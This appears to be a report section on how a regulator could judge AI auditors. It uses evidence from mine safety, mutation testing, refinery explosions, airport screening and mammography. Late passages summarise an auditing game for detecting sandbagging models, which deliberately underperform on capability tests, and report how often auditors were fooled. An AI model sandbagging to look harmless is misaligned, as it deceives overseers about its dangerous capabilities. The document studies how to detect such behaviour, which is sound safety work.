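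The study does not support a fixed ratio. Because odds ratios multiply, the figures in the middle column imply that about 25 events without injury raise the odds of a death as much as one disabling injury, and those in the last column imply about 16. (Yorio and Moore give 83 instead of 25, but they seem to have divided one percentage by the other.) The results also depended on how they measured severity. When they grouped mines by total working days lost to injuries and allowed for hours worked, mines that had lost 1 to 16 days were no more likely to have a death the next year than mines that had lost none, but the odds were 2.69 times as high for mines that had lost more than 100 days.

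Yorio and Moore conclude that a mine with fewer minor incidents should expect fewer deaths, though nobody can say how many fewer. Moore and colleagues again found that less severe incidents could predict deaths in the following year. Neither result proves that cutting minor incidents saves lives. Fewer incidents would mean fewer deaths if managers had fixed a cause that both shared, but not if workers had merely stopped reporting their injuries. Yorio and Moore did not compare the causes of minor and fatal accidents, and they acknowledge that mines may not have reported every incident.

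The mining data give regulators of AI auditors a reason to care which small deviations go into a grade, because events that could have been disasters seem to be more informative than minor harms in general. The data also suggest how shared causes could help an auditor find severe failures, but only if its methods include looking for causes. An inspector who asks why rock fell, instead of only recording the fall, may find the weak supports that would later have killed someone.

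### Shared methods: artificial bugs in software

The best evidence about shared methods comes from software testing. Programmers check a program with a test suite, a collection of tests that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. When a suite finds no bugs, either the program is good or the suite is weak. The result is just as hard to interpret when an auditor finds no failures.

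Mutation testing is a way to find out which. It has four steps:

1. Start with a program that passes all its tests.
2. Make many copies of it, each with one small artificial bug. A tool does this automatically, for instance by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than" or by deleting a line. The altered copies are called mutants.
3. Run the test suite on every copy.
4. Count a copy as caught if at least one test fails. The share of copies caught is the suite's mutation score.

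The function below returns the smaller of two numbers. It comes from a university lecture, *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*

```
int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b) return a;
    return b;
}
```

Suppose the suite has a single test, which checks that `min(1, 2)` returns 1. The table shows what happens to four altered copies, and what a second test, `min(2, 1)`, would add. The correct answer is 1 in both tests. (The lecture has the first three copies, and the fourth is an addition.)

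| Change to the program | Result of `min(1, 2)` | Result of `min(2, 1)` |
|---|---|---|
| Replace `a < b` with `a > b` | 2 (caught) | 2 (caught) |
| Delete the line with the comparison | 2 (caught) | 1 (missed) |
| Replace `a < b` with `a <= b` | 1 (missed) | 1 (missed) |
| Replace `a < b` with `true` | 1 (missed) | 2 (caught) |

No test could catch the copy with `a <= b`, because it behaves differently only when the two numbers are equal, and then the program returns the same value either way. Testers try to leave such copies out of the score. The first test catches two of the other three, for a score of 67%. Adding the second test raises the score to 100%.

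A test suite's score on bugs inserted by a tool is useful only if suites that catch these bugs also catch real ones, which are often more complicated. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) proposed that tests sensitive enough to expose every simple error will also expose more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect and offered it as a principle drawn from experience, which they had no hope of proving.

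To see why it might hold, suppose a programmer misunderstood the request and wrote ten lines of code that return whichever number is further from zero. No single small change to the original would produce this program, but both tests expose it because it returns 2 each time. A test that can catch one wrong symbol must run the right part of the program and check the answer exactly, and a larger mistake will usually give wrong answers for more inputs. By the same reasoning, an auditor whose methods reveal when engineers have made a safety test slightly easier should also discover when they have rigged one completely.

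The coupling effect can fail even in this small example. A program that returned the average of the two numbers, rounded down, would pass both tests, since the average of 1 and 2 rounds down to 1. The suite would miss this serious bug despite its perfect score.

### Artificial bugs compared with real ones

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that automatically generated bugs were similar to real ones, while bugs planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. But their real bugs all came from one program of about 6,000 lines.

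The lecture discusses *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014), which used 357 real bugs from five open-source programs totalling 321,000 lines of code. For each bug, the researchers took the developers' tests from before anyone had noticed it, then made a second suite by adding one test that the developers had written to expose it. Only the second suite caught the bug. The researchers then ran both suites on artificial bugs, about 230,000 in all, to see whether the second suite also caught more of those.

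The added test raised the suite's score for 73% of the real bugs. Some of the added tests caught more artificial bugs because they ran parts of the program that no earlier test had reached. Where the added test reached no new code, the score still rose in 59% of cases, but on average the test caught only two more artificial bugs. A single important improvement to a suite may therefore barely change its score.

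Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. For 194 of the real bugs, some suites caught the bug and others missed it. In 182 of these cases, the suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison included only artificial bugs in code that both suites had run.

That leaves 95 real bugs with no artificial counterpart. Just and colleagues examined each by hand and thought that better tools could imitate 32 of them, for example by swapping two inputs that a programmer might confuse. They saw no obvious way to imitate the other 63, which made up more than one in six of all the real bugs. In 37 of these, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, and the fix was to modify or rewrite it. Seven came from code that should not have been there, and in five the programmer had called a similar but wrong function. The remaining 14 included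 misused software libraries and errors in computer arithmetic.

One of the arithmetic errors shows how subtle these bugs can be. A program checked whether either of two whole numbers was zero by multiplying them and testing whether the product was zero. This is sound algebra, but if the product is too large for its allotted space in the computer, the stored result can be zero when neither number is. With 32-bit numbers, this happens when a program multiplies 65,536 by itself.

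The wrong algorithms are more worrying for auditing. Artificial bugs imitate slips in carrying out a plan, but a wrong algorithm is a bad plan that the programmer may have carried out perfectly. An AI developer could likewise run every safety test exactly as its rules require while testing for the wrong danger. Even an auditor who is excellent at spotting departures from the rules might have no way of noticing that mistake.

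### The effect of test suite size

A larger test suite tends to catch more bugs of every kind, so it might score well on both artificial and real bugs simply because it has more tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, checked this with 231 real bugs in Java programs and 68 in C programs. For each bug, they drew thousands of random suites from a large pool of tests and measured the correlation between a suite's mutation score (the share of artificial bugs it catches) and whether it caught the real bug. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 is the maximum. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when all the suites were the same size.

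Test suites with high scores were still better at catching some real bugs. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring 10% of suites with random suites of the same size and found a significant improvement for 138 of the Java bugs and 59 of the C bugs. For those bugs, the top suites' chance of detection was higher by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C.

They also found a likely reason for the weak correlations. Half of the real bugs had at least one very close artificial match, meaning that nearly the same tests caught both. But only about 1% of all the artificial bugs resembled the real bug even moderately, and the rest added noise to the score.

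Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, objected to this way of controlling for size. Four of the eight had also worked on the 2014 study, so they were partly defending their own result, but they make a good statistical point. For one of the bugs, the pool held 6,068 tests, of which 23 could catch it. If each suite is a random tenth of the pool, about 91% of suites will include at least one of those 23 and catch the bug, whatever their scores. This limits the correlation to about 0.56, even if the underlying relationship is perfect. For some bugs and sizes, the limit was below 0.1.

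They preferred to build test suites one test at a time, adding a test only if it caught an artificial bug that the earlier tests had missed. These suites caught more real bugs than random suites of the same size. Choosing tests that ran new parts of the program worked at least as well at first, but soon there were no new parts left to run. The best approach was to run all the code first and then add tests that caught the remaining artificial bugs.

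Both teams found that testers who pursue artificial bugs catch more real ones. They disagree about how well the score ranks test suites of equal size. A regulator grading auditors would mostly want a ranking, so small deviations may be more useful for training auditors than for choosing between them.

An auditor's effort corresponds to the size of a test suite. A firm with twice the staff may find more small deviations and more severe failures, and a regulator that only wants to know which firm finds more has no reason to correct for the difference in staff. But an auditor can decide where its staff spend their time, whereas every test in a suite runs on every copy of the program. If the regulator grades only small deviations, an auditor could improve its grade by moving people away from the search for severe failures.

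### What auditors would need to have in common with test suites

A test suite uses the same methods on artificial and real bugs, but an auditor may check documents with one team and test models with another, or have nobody who can test models. A regulator relying on the coupling effect would therefore need to know how an auditor found each deviation, and should give credit only when the same steps could have exposed a severe failure. Comparing test records with computing bills would earn credit, but noticing a missing signature probably would not.

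The regulator would also have to choose the deviations well. Roof falls predicted deaths in mines when ordinary injuries did not, and only about one artificial bug in a hundred behaved much like the real bug. A count of every departure from a developer's safety rules could be almost all noise. Better candidates would be events that might have been severe failures under slightly different conditions, such as a monitoring system being switched off for a day when no dangerous model happened to be running. Some severe failures will have no small counterpart, as with the wrong algorithms, and the regulator would have to test for those another way.

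Above all, someone would have to check that the link holds for auditors. Just and colleagues could do this for software because developers had kept a record of hundreds of real bugs, along with the corrected programs and the tests that exposed the bugs. AI regulators have no such collection of severe failures showing which auditors caught each one. If severe failures occur in one of every 200 audits, collecting 357 of them would take about 71,000 audits.

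## The case against small deviations: serious failures with different causes

For years, oil companies measured their safety by counting minor injuries, much as a regulator might count the small deviations that an auditor finds. Some sites with excellent injury records later exploded, and the causes of the explosions had little to do with the causes of the injuries.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) traced the causes in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). At the CSB's urging, BP also appointed an independent panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at all five of its US refineries. The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) warned that time without an accident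 does not necessarily mean that all is well.

Workers were restarting part of the refinery after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out, against the written procedure. The tower's gauge covered only the lowest few feet, and it was faulty. Sixteen minutes before the explosion it showed 7.9 feet when the real level was 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it safely. It formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the equipment that overflowed.

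BP had been measuring injuries at the refinery, and the injury rate there was a third of the industry average. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting executive that the rate was the "best ever". Three workers died there that year, but BP's rate counted a death the same as any other injury. The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004.

Meanwhile, leaks and other accidental releases of chemicals at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery completed 79% of its follow-up actions on chemical safety, down from 95% and below the target of 90%. In more than three quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not check the computer records that showed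 it. According to the CSB, the problems on the day of the explosion were more serious than in those earlier startups but similar in kind.

Good injury figures hid these problems because the two kinds of accident require different precautions. A handrail prevents falls but doesn't fix a faulty gauge. Executives saw injuries declining and thought that safety in general was improving. Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who sat on the Baker panel, told Congress that the figures had given BP a "false sense of confidence" (Bowman (2007), in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. “Skip” Bowman*). Explosions were too rare to correct the mistake. In August 2004, the refinery's manager for chemical safety told colleagues that such accidents were easy to ignore because they seldom happened. That year, he and two other BP engineers had published lessons from earlier accidents at a BP refinery in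 Scotland, including that days off work are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident.

The refinery's inspectors are a closer parallel to AI auditors. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. It still visited Texas City several times in the years before the explosion, mostly in response to deaths, but did not identify the danger of a catastrophe. After the explosion it found 301 flagrant violations and fined BP $21 million. Comparing the earlier and later inspections is a little unfair, since a visit after a single death has a narrower purpose, and the later inspectors knew what to look for. But the CSB also found that few OSHA inspectors had the specialised training to examine a complex chemical plant, and an inspector without it can be very good at spotting unsafe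 ladders but not know how a distillation tower fails.

BP's internal auditors reported in 2003 that the refinery's infrastructure and equipment were in poor condition, and several later reviews also found serious faults. The CSB describes the managers' usual response as too little, too late. So a better auditor might not have prevented the explosion.

### Personal safety and process safety

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, explains the mistake in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009) by separating two kinds of hazard. Process hazards, such as releases of toxic gas or flammable liquid, arise from what a plant does with its materials. Personal hazards, such as falls, trips and vehicle accidents, can injure individual workers but may have little to do with the plant's chemicals. Most injuries and deaths at work come from personal hazards, so injury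 figures mainly measure how well a company controls those.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2008) repeats Hopkins's example of an airline. An airline should try to prevent back injuries among its baggage handlers, but nobody at the airline would expect fewer back injuries to make its planes safer. Hopkins thinks the oil industry missed this point at Texas City and earlier at Longford in Australia, where an Esso gas plant had an impeccable record on injuries before it exploded.

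The Deepwater Horizon disaster followed the same pattern. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier, employees and BP officials had been celebrating the rig's safety record (EHS Today's *Reducing Minor Injuries Does Not Translate to Reduction in Serious Injuries*). Reimer notes in *Process Safety vs. Personal Safety* that the presidential report on the disaster repeated the CSB's finding about Texas City, that BP's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety instead of process safety. Hopkins says that when people in the Gulf talked about safety, they meant personal safety (Future Media Training's *Learnings from the Deepwater Horizon Disaster*).

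These cases show that a site can have an excellent injury record and still be severely dangerous. They can't show how often that happens, because many sites with few injuries never explode, and nobody writes a long report about them. We need figures from many workplaces, including those where nothing went wrong, to estimate that.

### How much of an injury rate is chance

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) examined the records of ten construction companies in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*. TRIR, or total recordable incident rate, is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, counting only injuries that needed more than first aid or kept someone from their normal job. Companies use it to choose contractors, judge managers and decide whether a safety programme has worked.

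Chance has a large effect on such a rate because injuries are uncommon. A company with 100 full-time workers and a true rate of one injury a year has a 37% chance of a year with no injuries and a 26% chance of a year with two or more, even if its safety doesn't change. Larger companies face the same problem. In one of Hallowell and colleagues' examples, one company has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and another has 24 in six million hours, a rate of 0.8. This nearly twofold difference could easily be luck, because the plausible range is 0.69 to 2.95 for the first company and 0.54 to 1.19 for the second. To measure a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working for a year.

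Hallowell and colleagues used each company's past injury rates to predict its later ones. They concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation in the rates was random. Their predictions were reasonably good only with at least 100 months of records, far more than a client has when it chooses a contractor. They also found no association between changes in a company's injury rate and deaths.

The size of the dataset is uncertain. The paper reports 3.26 trillion hours of work, and Hallowell (2023) repeats the figure of more than three trillion. The paper gives the period as 15 years in one passage and 17 in another. Over either period, that many hours would require about 100 million full-time workers at ten companies. If the true figure is 3.26 billion hours, the companies would have needed only about 100,000 workers in total, which is much more plausible.

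Hallowell and colleagues infer that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons, but their own estimate of how much injury rates depend on chance weakens this inference. If only 4% of the variation in injury rates reflects anything lasting about a company, the correlation between that rate and even a perfect measure of the company's danger could not exceed about 0.2, the square root of 0.04. Deaths are far from a perfect measure because they are rarer than injuries and also depend on luck. A real link could therefore exist without showing up in ten companies' records, and they don't report how strong a link they could have ruled out.

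The sounder conclusion is the practical one that clients can learn very little about the danger of a death from a company's injury rate, whether or not injuries and deaths share causes. Yorio and Moore's much larger study of American mines supports this, since ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths once the calculation allowed for hours worked and other incidents. A regulator should expect similar trouble judging an auditor that reports only a handful of small deviations a year.

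### Minor injuries that could have killed

An injury rate also mixes events that could have killed someone with events that could not. If a worker falls from a roof, lands on a lower ledge and breaks a wrist, only the position of the ledge has prevented a death. The rate counts that injury the same as a wrist broken by tripping on a flat floor.

According to Krause (2010), *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities*, researchers separated serious injuries from minor ones because companies' injury rates had fallen over the previous five years while their rates of serious injury and death had stayed flat or risen. Seven multinational companies, including ExxonMobil and Shell, took part in a study of the problem. ASSP's *Study Reveals Precursors & Paradigms* reports that they supplied two years of records, with 1,028 cases from a workforce of about a million.

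Only about a fifth of the recordable injuries could have been serious or fatal. ISHN's *Preventing serious injuries and fatalities* quotes Krause giving the figure as about 20% in findings released in 2011. Ashraf and Gwilt (2026) give 21% for what appears to be the same research, but date it to 2015. The figure depends on judging what each injury might have become, and reviewers might disagree. Krause's firm also sold safety advice, so it stood to gain if companies thought their existing methods had failed. Still, one in five would explain the pattern that worried the companies.

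Suppose a site has 100 minor injuries a year, 21 of which could have killed someone. Its managers put down non-slip mats and hand out better gloves, and injuries fall to 60. If none of the 40 prevented injuries could have been fatal, the injury rate has fallen by 40%, but the site still has 21 potentially fatal injuries a year. An auditor's record could mislead in the same way. If auditors were scored by the number of small deviations they reported, one that reported 100, including 5 that could have become severe failures, would outscore one that reported 50, including 20 that could have.

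### When small accidents do help

The figure of one in five also means that some minor injuries are worth studying. In 2015, the safety researcher Bellamy compared fatal accidents at work with non-fatal ones, and major accidents at hazardous plants with everyday accidents to workers. She concluded that studying the smaller accidents can help prevent the larger ones, provided that both involve the same type of hazard. Studying bruises from ladder falls can help a company prevent deaths from ladder falls. It would not help prevent a gas explosion, but studying small gas leaks might.

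Personal and process safety are related, even though Hopkins distinguishes between them. In September 2004, three workers at Texas City opened a pipe that they believed was safely isolated. Hot water and steam burned all three, and two died. The pipework had no means of checking whether it was still under pressure. Most injury statistics would count this as an accident to individual workers, but the CSB classed it as a process accident because industry guidelines on process safety cover all process hazards and include the opening of such equipment. An investigator could have learned something from the accident about the control of the whole plant.

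Bellamy's condition is stricter than it may seem, because even two accidents in the same room can involve different hazards. A deviation is informative when it is a step toward the failure that the regulator fears. To check this, a regulator can ask what else would have had to go wrong for that failure to happen. When liquid rose above the gauge in earlier startups at Texas City, the tower was already partway to overflowing, and it would have overflowed if pumping had continued and the alarm had failed to sound. A worker also strained his back beside the same tower, but even a worse back injury could not have caused an explosion.

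Auditors have fewer deviations to find if only those on the path to a severe failure count. Bellamy (2018) describes a Dutch database with more than 30,000 accidents to workers from 1998 to 2014, about 1,800 a year, but only 330 releases at major-hazard sites from 2004 to 2018, or 22 a year. If only one in five small deviations lay on the path to a severe failure, the auditor that could encounter 42 small deviations in 11 weeks would need about a year to encounter 42 relevant ones, which is still far less than the 210 years needed to encounter as many severe failures.

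### The defenders' reply

Those who favor judging auditors on small deviations can accept nearly all of this evidence and still keep their proposal. In their view, BP relied on a measure that improved while the danger grew, and ignored a good one. Its leaks, each a small failure to keep dangerous chemicals inside the equipment, rose by 52% in two years. A regulator that graded refineries on leaks, or on how often liquid rose too high in a tower, would have been alarmed about Texas City long before 2005.

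Hopkins largely agrees, although he is among the best-known critics of injury rates. He argues that where disasters are too rare to give a meaningful rate, companies must count the more frequent events that come before them. BP's internal report on the explosion reached a similar conclusion. Hopkins also rejects the idea, found in places in the Baker panel's report, that injury rates failed because they record past events. They failed because they measured a different hazard, and leak counts record past events too.

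The reply works only if someone knows the path in advance. BP's engineers repeatedly held formal reviews of what could go wrong in that part of the refinery, but did not identify an overfilled tower as a way for liquid to escape, so nobody listed the gauge as critical or gave it priority for maintenance. These engineers were specialists in an old industry with many past explosions to learn from, whereas AI regulators have to identify paths to failures that mostly have not happened yet. If regulators choose the wrong deviations, they will give auditors high grades for finding them and may not discover the mistake until a severe failure occurs.

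A second difficulty is that some warnings are too unusual to count. Before the Longford explosion, equipment at the plant became abnormally cold, and Hopkins thinks managers should have treated this as a warning. But no company keeps a yearly rate of events that nobody expected. He advises companies to look for such signs and act on them without necessarily turning them into a performance measure. A regulator that counts deviations on a fixed list would give little credit to an auditor who is good at noticing when something is odd.

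The objection therefore holds in a narrower form. Small deviations can be useful evidence about severe failures of the same kind, but a regulator needs some reason other than a long record of good scores to believe that it has picked the right kind.

### An example from AI

Suppose a regulator fears that a model could break into other organisations' computers. One auditor records every time the model gets a requested format wrong, for example by leaving a column out of a table, and every time it refuses a harmless question. These errors are common and easy to count, but none of them is a step towards a break-in. The developer could fix them all without changing the model's ability to break into a network. A more capable model would probably make fewer such errors, so the developer's score could improve while the danger grew, as at Texas City, where injuries fell while leaks increased.

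A second auditor puts each new version of the model in a simulated company network and records how far it gets. The first version finds a weak password but cannot use it. The second uses a password to enter one machine, and the third moves from that machine to another. No version has completed a break-in, but each has come closer than the last. Models made similar partial progress in METR's 2023 test of self-replication.

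Some refusal errors do matter. A model that won't explain how a firewall works is merely unhelpful, but one that agrees to write part of a working attack for a stranger could help criminals misuse AI. That error is still little evidence of whether the model might attack a network unprompted. The same deviation can contribute to one severe failure and not to another, so a regulator has to name the failure before it chooses which deviations to count.

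Hopkins sorts process safety measures into three types, which help show what the regulator could count. The last column adds invented counterparts for AI.

| What the measure counts | At a refinery | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | Share of alarm tests done on time | Share of planned hacking tests done on time |
| Failures found in tests | Share of alarms that fail a test | Share of simulated attacks in which the model enters a machine |
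| Failures in use | Alarms that fail when operators need them | Times the model enters a real system without permission |

Hopkins prefers to count failures in use when there are enough to calculate a rate, because each one shows that a real protection failed. Where they are too rare, he would move up the table only as far as needed to find events common enough to count. The first row is the least reliable measure, since a company can run every test on time and still have alarms that don't work. For AI, the middle row may often be the best available measure.

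The middle row would also give some evidence of the auditor's skill, because setting up a realistic network and getting the model to try its hardest takes much the same skill whether the model enters one machine or the whole company. Counting missing columns takes none of that skill. But the simulation covers only the routes into a network that its designers thought of. If the model were best at persuading employees to hand over their passwords, and the simulated company had no employees, even the second auditor would miss that ability.

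## Testing auditors with planted faults

A regulator can test an auditor without waiting for a severe failure by having someone plant known faults in a system and counting how many the auditor finds. Because the number of planted faults is known, the regulator can calculate the auditor's detection rate, which isn't possible in an ordinary audit, where nobody knows how many faults there are. The regulator can also have severe faults planted, so it doesn't have to guess from small deviations how the auditor would cope with them. Software testers do something similar with artificial bugs, and airports have tested their staff this way for years.

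### Fake threats at airports

Airport security screeners look at X-ray images of bags and almost never see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a fake. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports do this with 1% to 4% of bags. EU rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few of the fakes, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

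Buser and colleagues studied 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years, to find out how many fakes it takes to measure a screener's skill. They used reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. In the early years, about 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to sort screeners roughly into better and worse. Decisions that affect someone's job call for at least 0.8, which took 214 fakes on average. Since a screener saw about 345 in a typical half-year, the airport could grade most of its staff within months.

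As hit rates rose to around 90%, screeners' scores had little room to differ, so reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 fake images in the last half-year, up from 93 in the first. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise old images. A regulator that reused planted faults to test AI auditors would have the same problem, especially if auditors told each other about the faults.

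Airports also run covert tests, in which testers try to carry weapons or fake explosives through a checkpoint. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported that screeners from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had failed 67 of 70 such tests. In one, a tester set off an alarm, and the screener who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. If the 70 tests were a fair sample, the true detection rate was between 1% and 12%, with 95% confidence. Seventy planted threats were thus enough to expose a serious weakness, but too few to show which of two similarly poor checkpoints was worse.

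The official results are secret. John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, could tell Congress only that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports (Roth (2015), in *TSA*). The government repeated the tests two years later. A source told Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark".

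Laboratories face a similar test. An outside body sends them proficiency samples whose contents it knows and checks their answers. Staff may take unusual care with a sample labelled as a test, so some organisers disguise test samples as routine ones.

### Why people miss rare things

Disguise matters partly because people search differently when they expect to find something. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for targets in images. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says that trained radiologists and TSA officers show the same effect, and describes it as stubborn.

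Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this in a working hospital. They took 100 old mammograms, half with confirmed cancer and half without, gave them fictitious names and slipped them into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Later, six of them read all 100 scans in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

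The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the test session. Of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, all six readers in the test session found seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The radiologists also raised more false alarms in the test session, on 27% of the healthy scans compared with 20% in normal work, though that difference could be due to chance.

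The test session also differed from ordinary practice in that readers in a laboratory know no patient is waiting for the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made people less careful in the test session, which makes rarity the likelier explanation for the gap. For a regulator, the cause matters less than the size of the gap. A regulator who graded this practice by its test session would have expected it to miss 12 of every 100 cancers, but it missed 30.

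How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An auditor that has practised on dozens of planted security flaws may therefore still be poor at noticing a kind of fault that almost never occurs.

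However, *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that researchers could readily reduce the misses. An AI audit lasts weeks, so a team has many chances to look again. The exact figures from X-rays and mammograms won't carry over. But an auditor who knows that half the systems in a test are faulty has much more reason to keep digging after a clean first look than one whose last hundred clients had nothing seriously wrong. The detection rate from a test full of faults is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the auditor's detection rate in real audits.

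Keeping planted faults rare would help, and airports and the hospital could do it because their screeners and radiologists look at thousands of images. An auditor doing 40 audits a year, with a planted fault in one of every 100, would need 105 years to face the 42 severe failures that the earlier comparison of two auditors required. With a planted fault in one of every ten audits, it would still need more than ten years. A regulator of AI auditors will probably have to accept tests with unrealistically many faults, at least when comparing firms.

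### A game with planted faults in AI models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a test of this sort with two partners. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe the result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means that a model does worse on a test than it could, which may lead an auditor to believe that a dangerous model is harmless. Taylor, Black and colleagues took the idea from an earlier blind auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025), but added clean models designed to look suspicious.

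One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on at least one test of ability, which the team could prove because it knew how to unlock their full performance. The other three were clean, though two had harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-answer. A second team of the same size had to work out which models were underperforming, using the models, their test results and a weaker model that it knew to be clean. To win, its confidence that a model was underperforming had to be at least 90% for each of the two that were and no more than 50% for each clean one. It also had to back its accusations with evidence a referee could follow.

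The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying out prompts and measuring activity inside the models. It then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was underperforming.

| Model | Truth | After 160 hours | After 240 hours, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforming | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforming | 93% | 49% |
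| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Flipping a coin for each model would typically get two or three right. After the first phase, the team was confident that only Cedar was fit for release, but Cedar was one of the two underperforming models.

Training was the most useful method. Showing an underperforming model a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. But this sometimes improved clean models too, so it was better at removing the fault than at identifying it. The team also ran out of time and never trained Yew. Taylor and colleagues think more training would probably have allowed the team to clear Yew and catch Oak.

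In a practice round, the first team had made five simpler models and put little effort into disguising them. Reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked on these models, though the second team still missed one that was underperforming. The second team's score therefore depended heavily on how hard the planted faults were to find, and a regulator could make almost any auditor look good or bad by changing the difficulty. Two auditors' scores are comparable only if they face the same faults or equally difficult ones.

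Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate. A large enough test looks feasible, though. The second team spent 48 person-hours per model in the final game. At that pace, an auditor could examine 42 faulty models and 42 clean ones in about 4,000 hours, or two years of work for one person. Somebody would also have to build the models, but every auditor could then take the same test until its details leaked.

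### Automated auditors

In some auditing tools, one AI model, the auditor, holds a conversation with the system under test, and another, the judge, grades the transcript. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) checked one such tool, SimpleAudit, on models whose safety they knew in advance. Each model came in two versions, one ordinary and one without its tendency to refuse harmful requests. SimpleAudit ran both versions through eight Norwegian-language scenarios about safety and law, ten times each.

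With the more capable auditors and judges, a random run of the safe version scored higher than a random run of the unsafe one at least 89% of the time, and every time for some models. Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri, passed the same checks.

The tool passed, but not every version of it could recognise severe failures. Gautam and colleagues compared several judges with a much stronger model. The smallest judge graded 44% of the cases that the stronger model considered severe as "low" or "pass". The two largest local judges did this for about 10% of such cases, and the stronger model contradicted itself in this way about 4% of the time. A judge can rank models correctly by safety and still play down the worst cases, as Gautam and colleagues point out, so a regulator that checked only the ranking would not notice the problem.

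These percentages measure disagreement with another model, which may also be wrong. The planted fault was also obvious. A model that has lost its refusals will show the fault in many conversations, but a severe failure that occurs only in unusual circumstances may not appear in eight scenarios. The checks can rule out a useless automated auditor, but they are weak evidence that one is good.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

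A planted fault can differ from a real one in ways its maker did not intend. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected threats. The screeners saw editing errors in 24% of the images, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They judged 26% implausible, for example because a gun lay on a purse too small to hide it. About a third had at least one of these problems. Screeners could therefore learn to look for bad editing instead of threats.

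Scores on these imperfect fakes still help predict how well screeners catch real objects. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests at the same airport, in which testers hid real objects in bags. Screeners caught 79% of these objects on average. A score one standard deviation higher on the fakes went with nearly one and a half times the odds of catching the real object. A screener with an average score would therefore catch roughly 79%, compared with 72% for one who scored a standard deviation below average and 85% for one who scored a standard deviation above.

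Screeners had higher hit rates on the fakes than in the covert tests, so a screener who spots 90% of the fakes should not expect to catch 90% of real weapons. The scores are more trustworthy for ranking screeners than for estimating what they would miss. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one set of data and none in another. Covert tests also use planted faults, and there are too few real bombers to check whether either score predicts which screeners would stop one.

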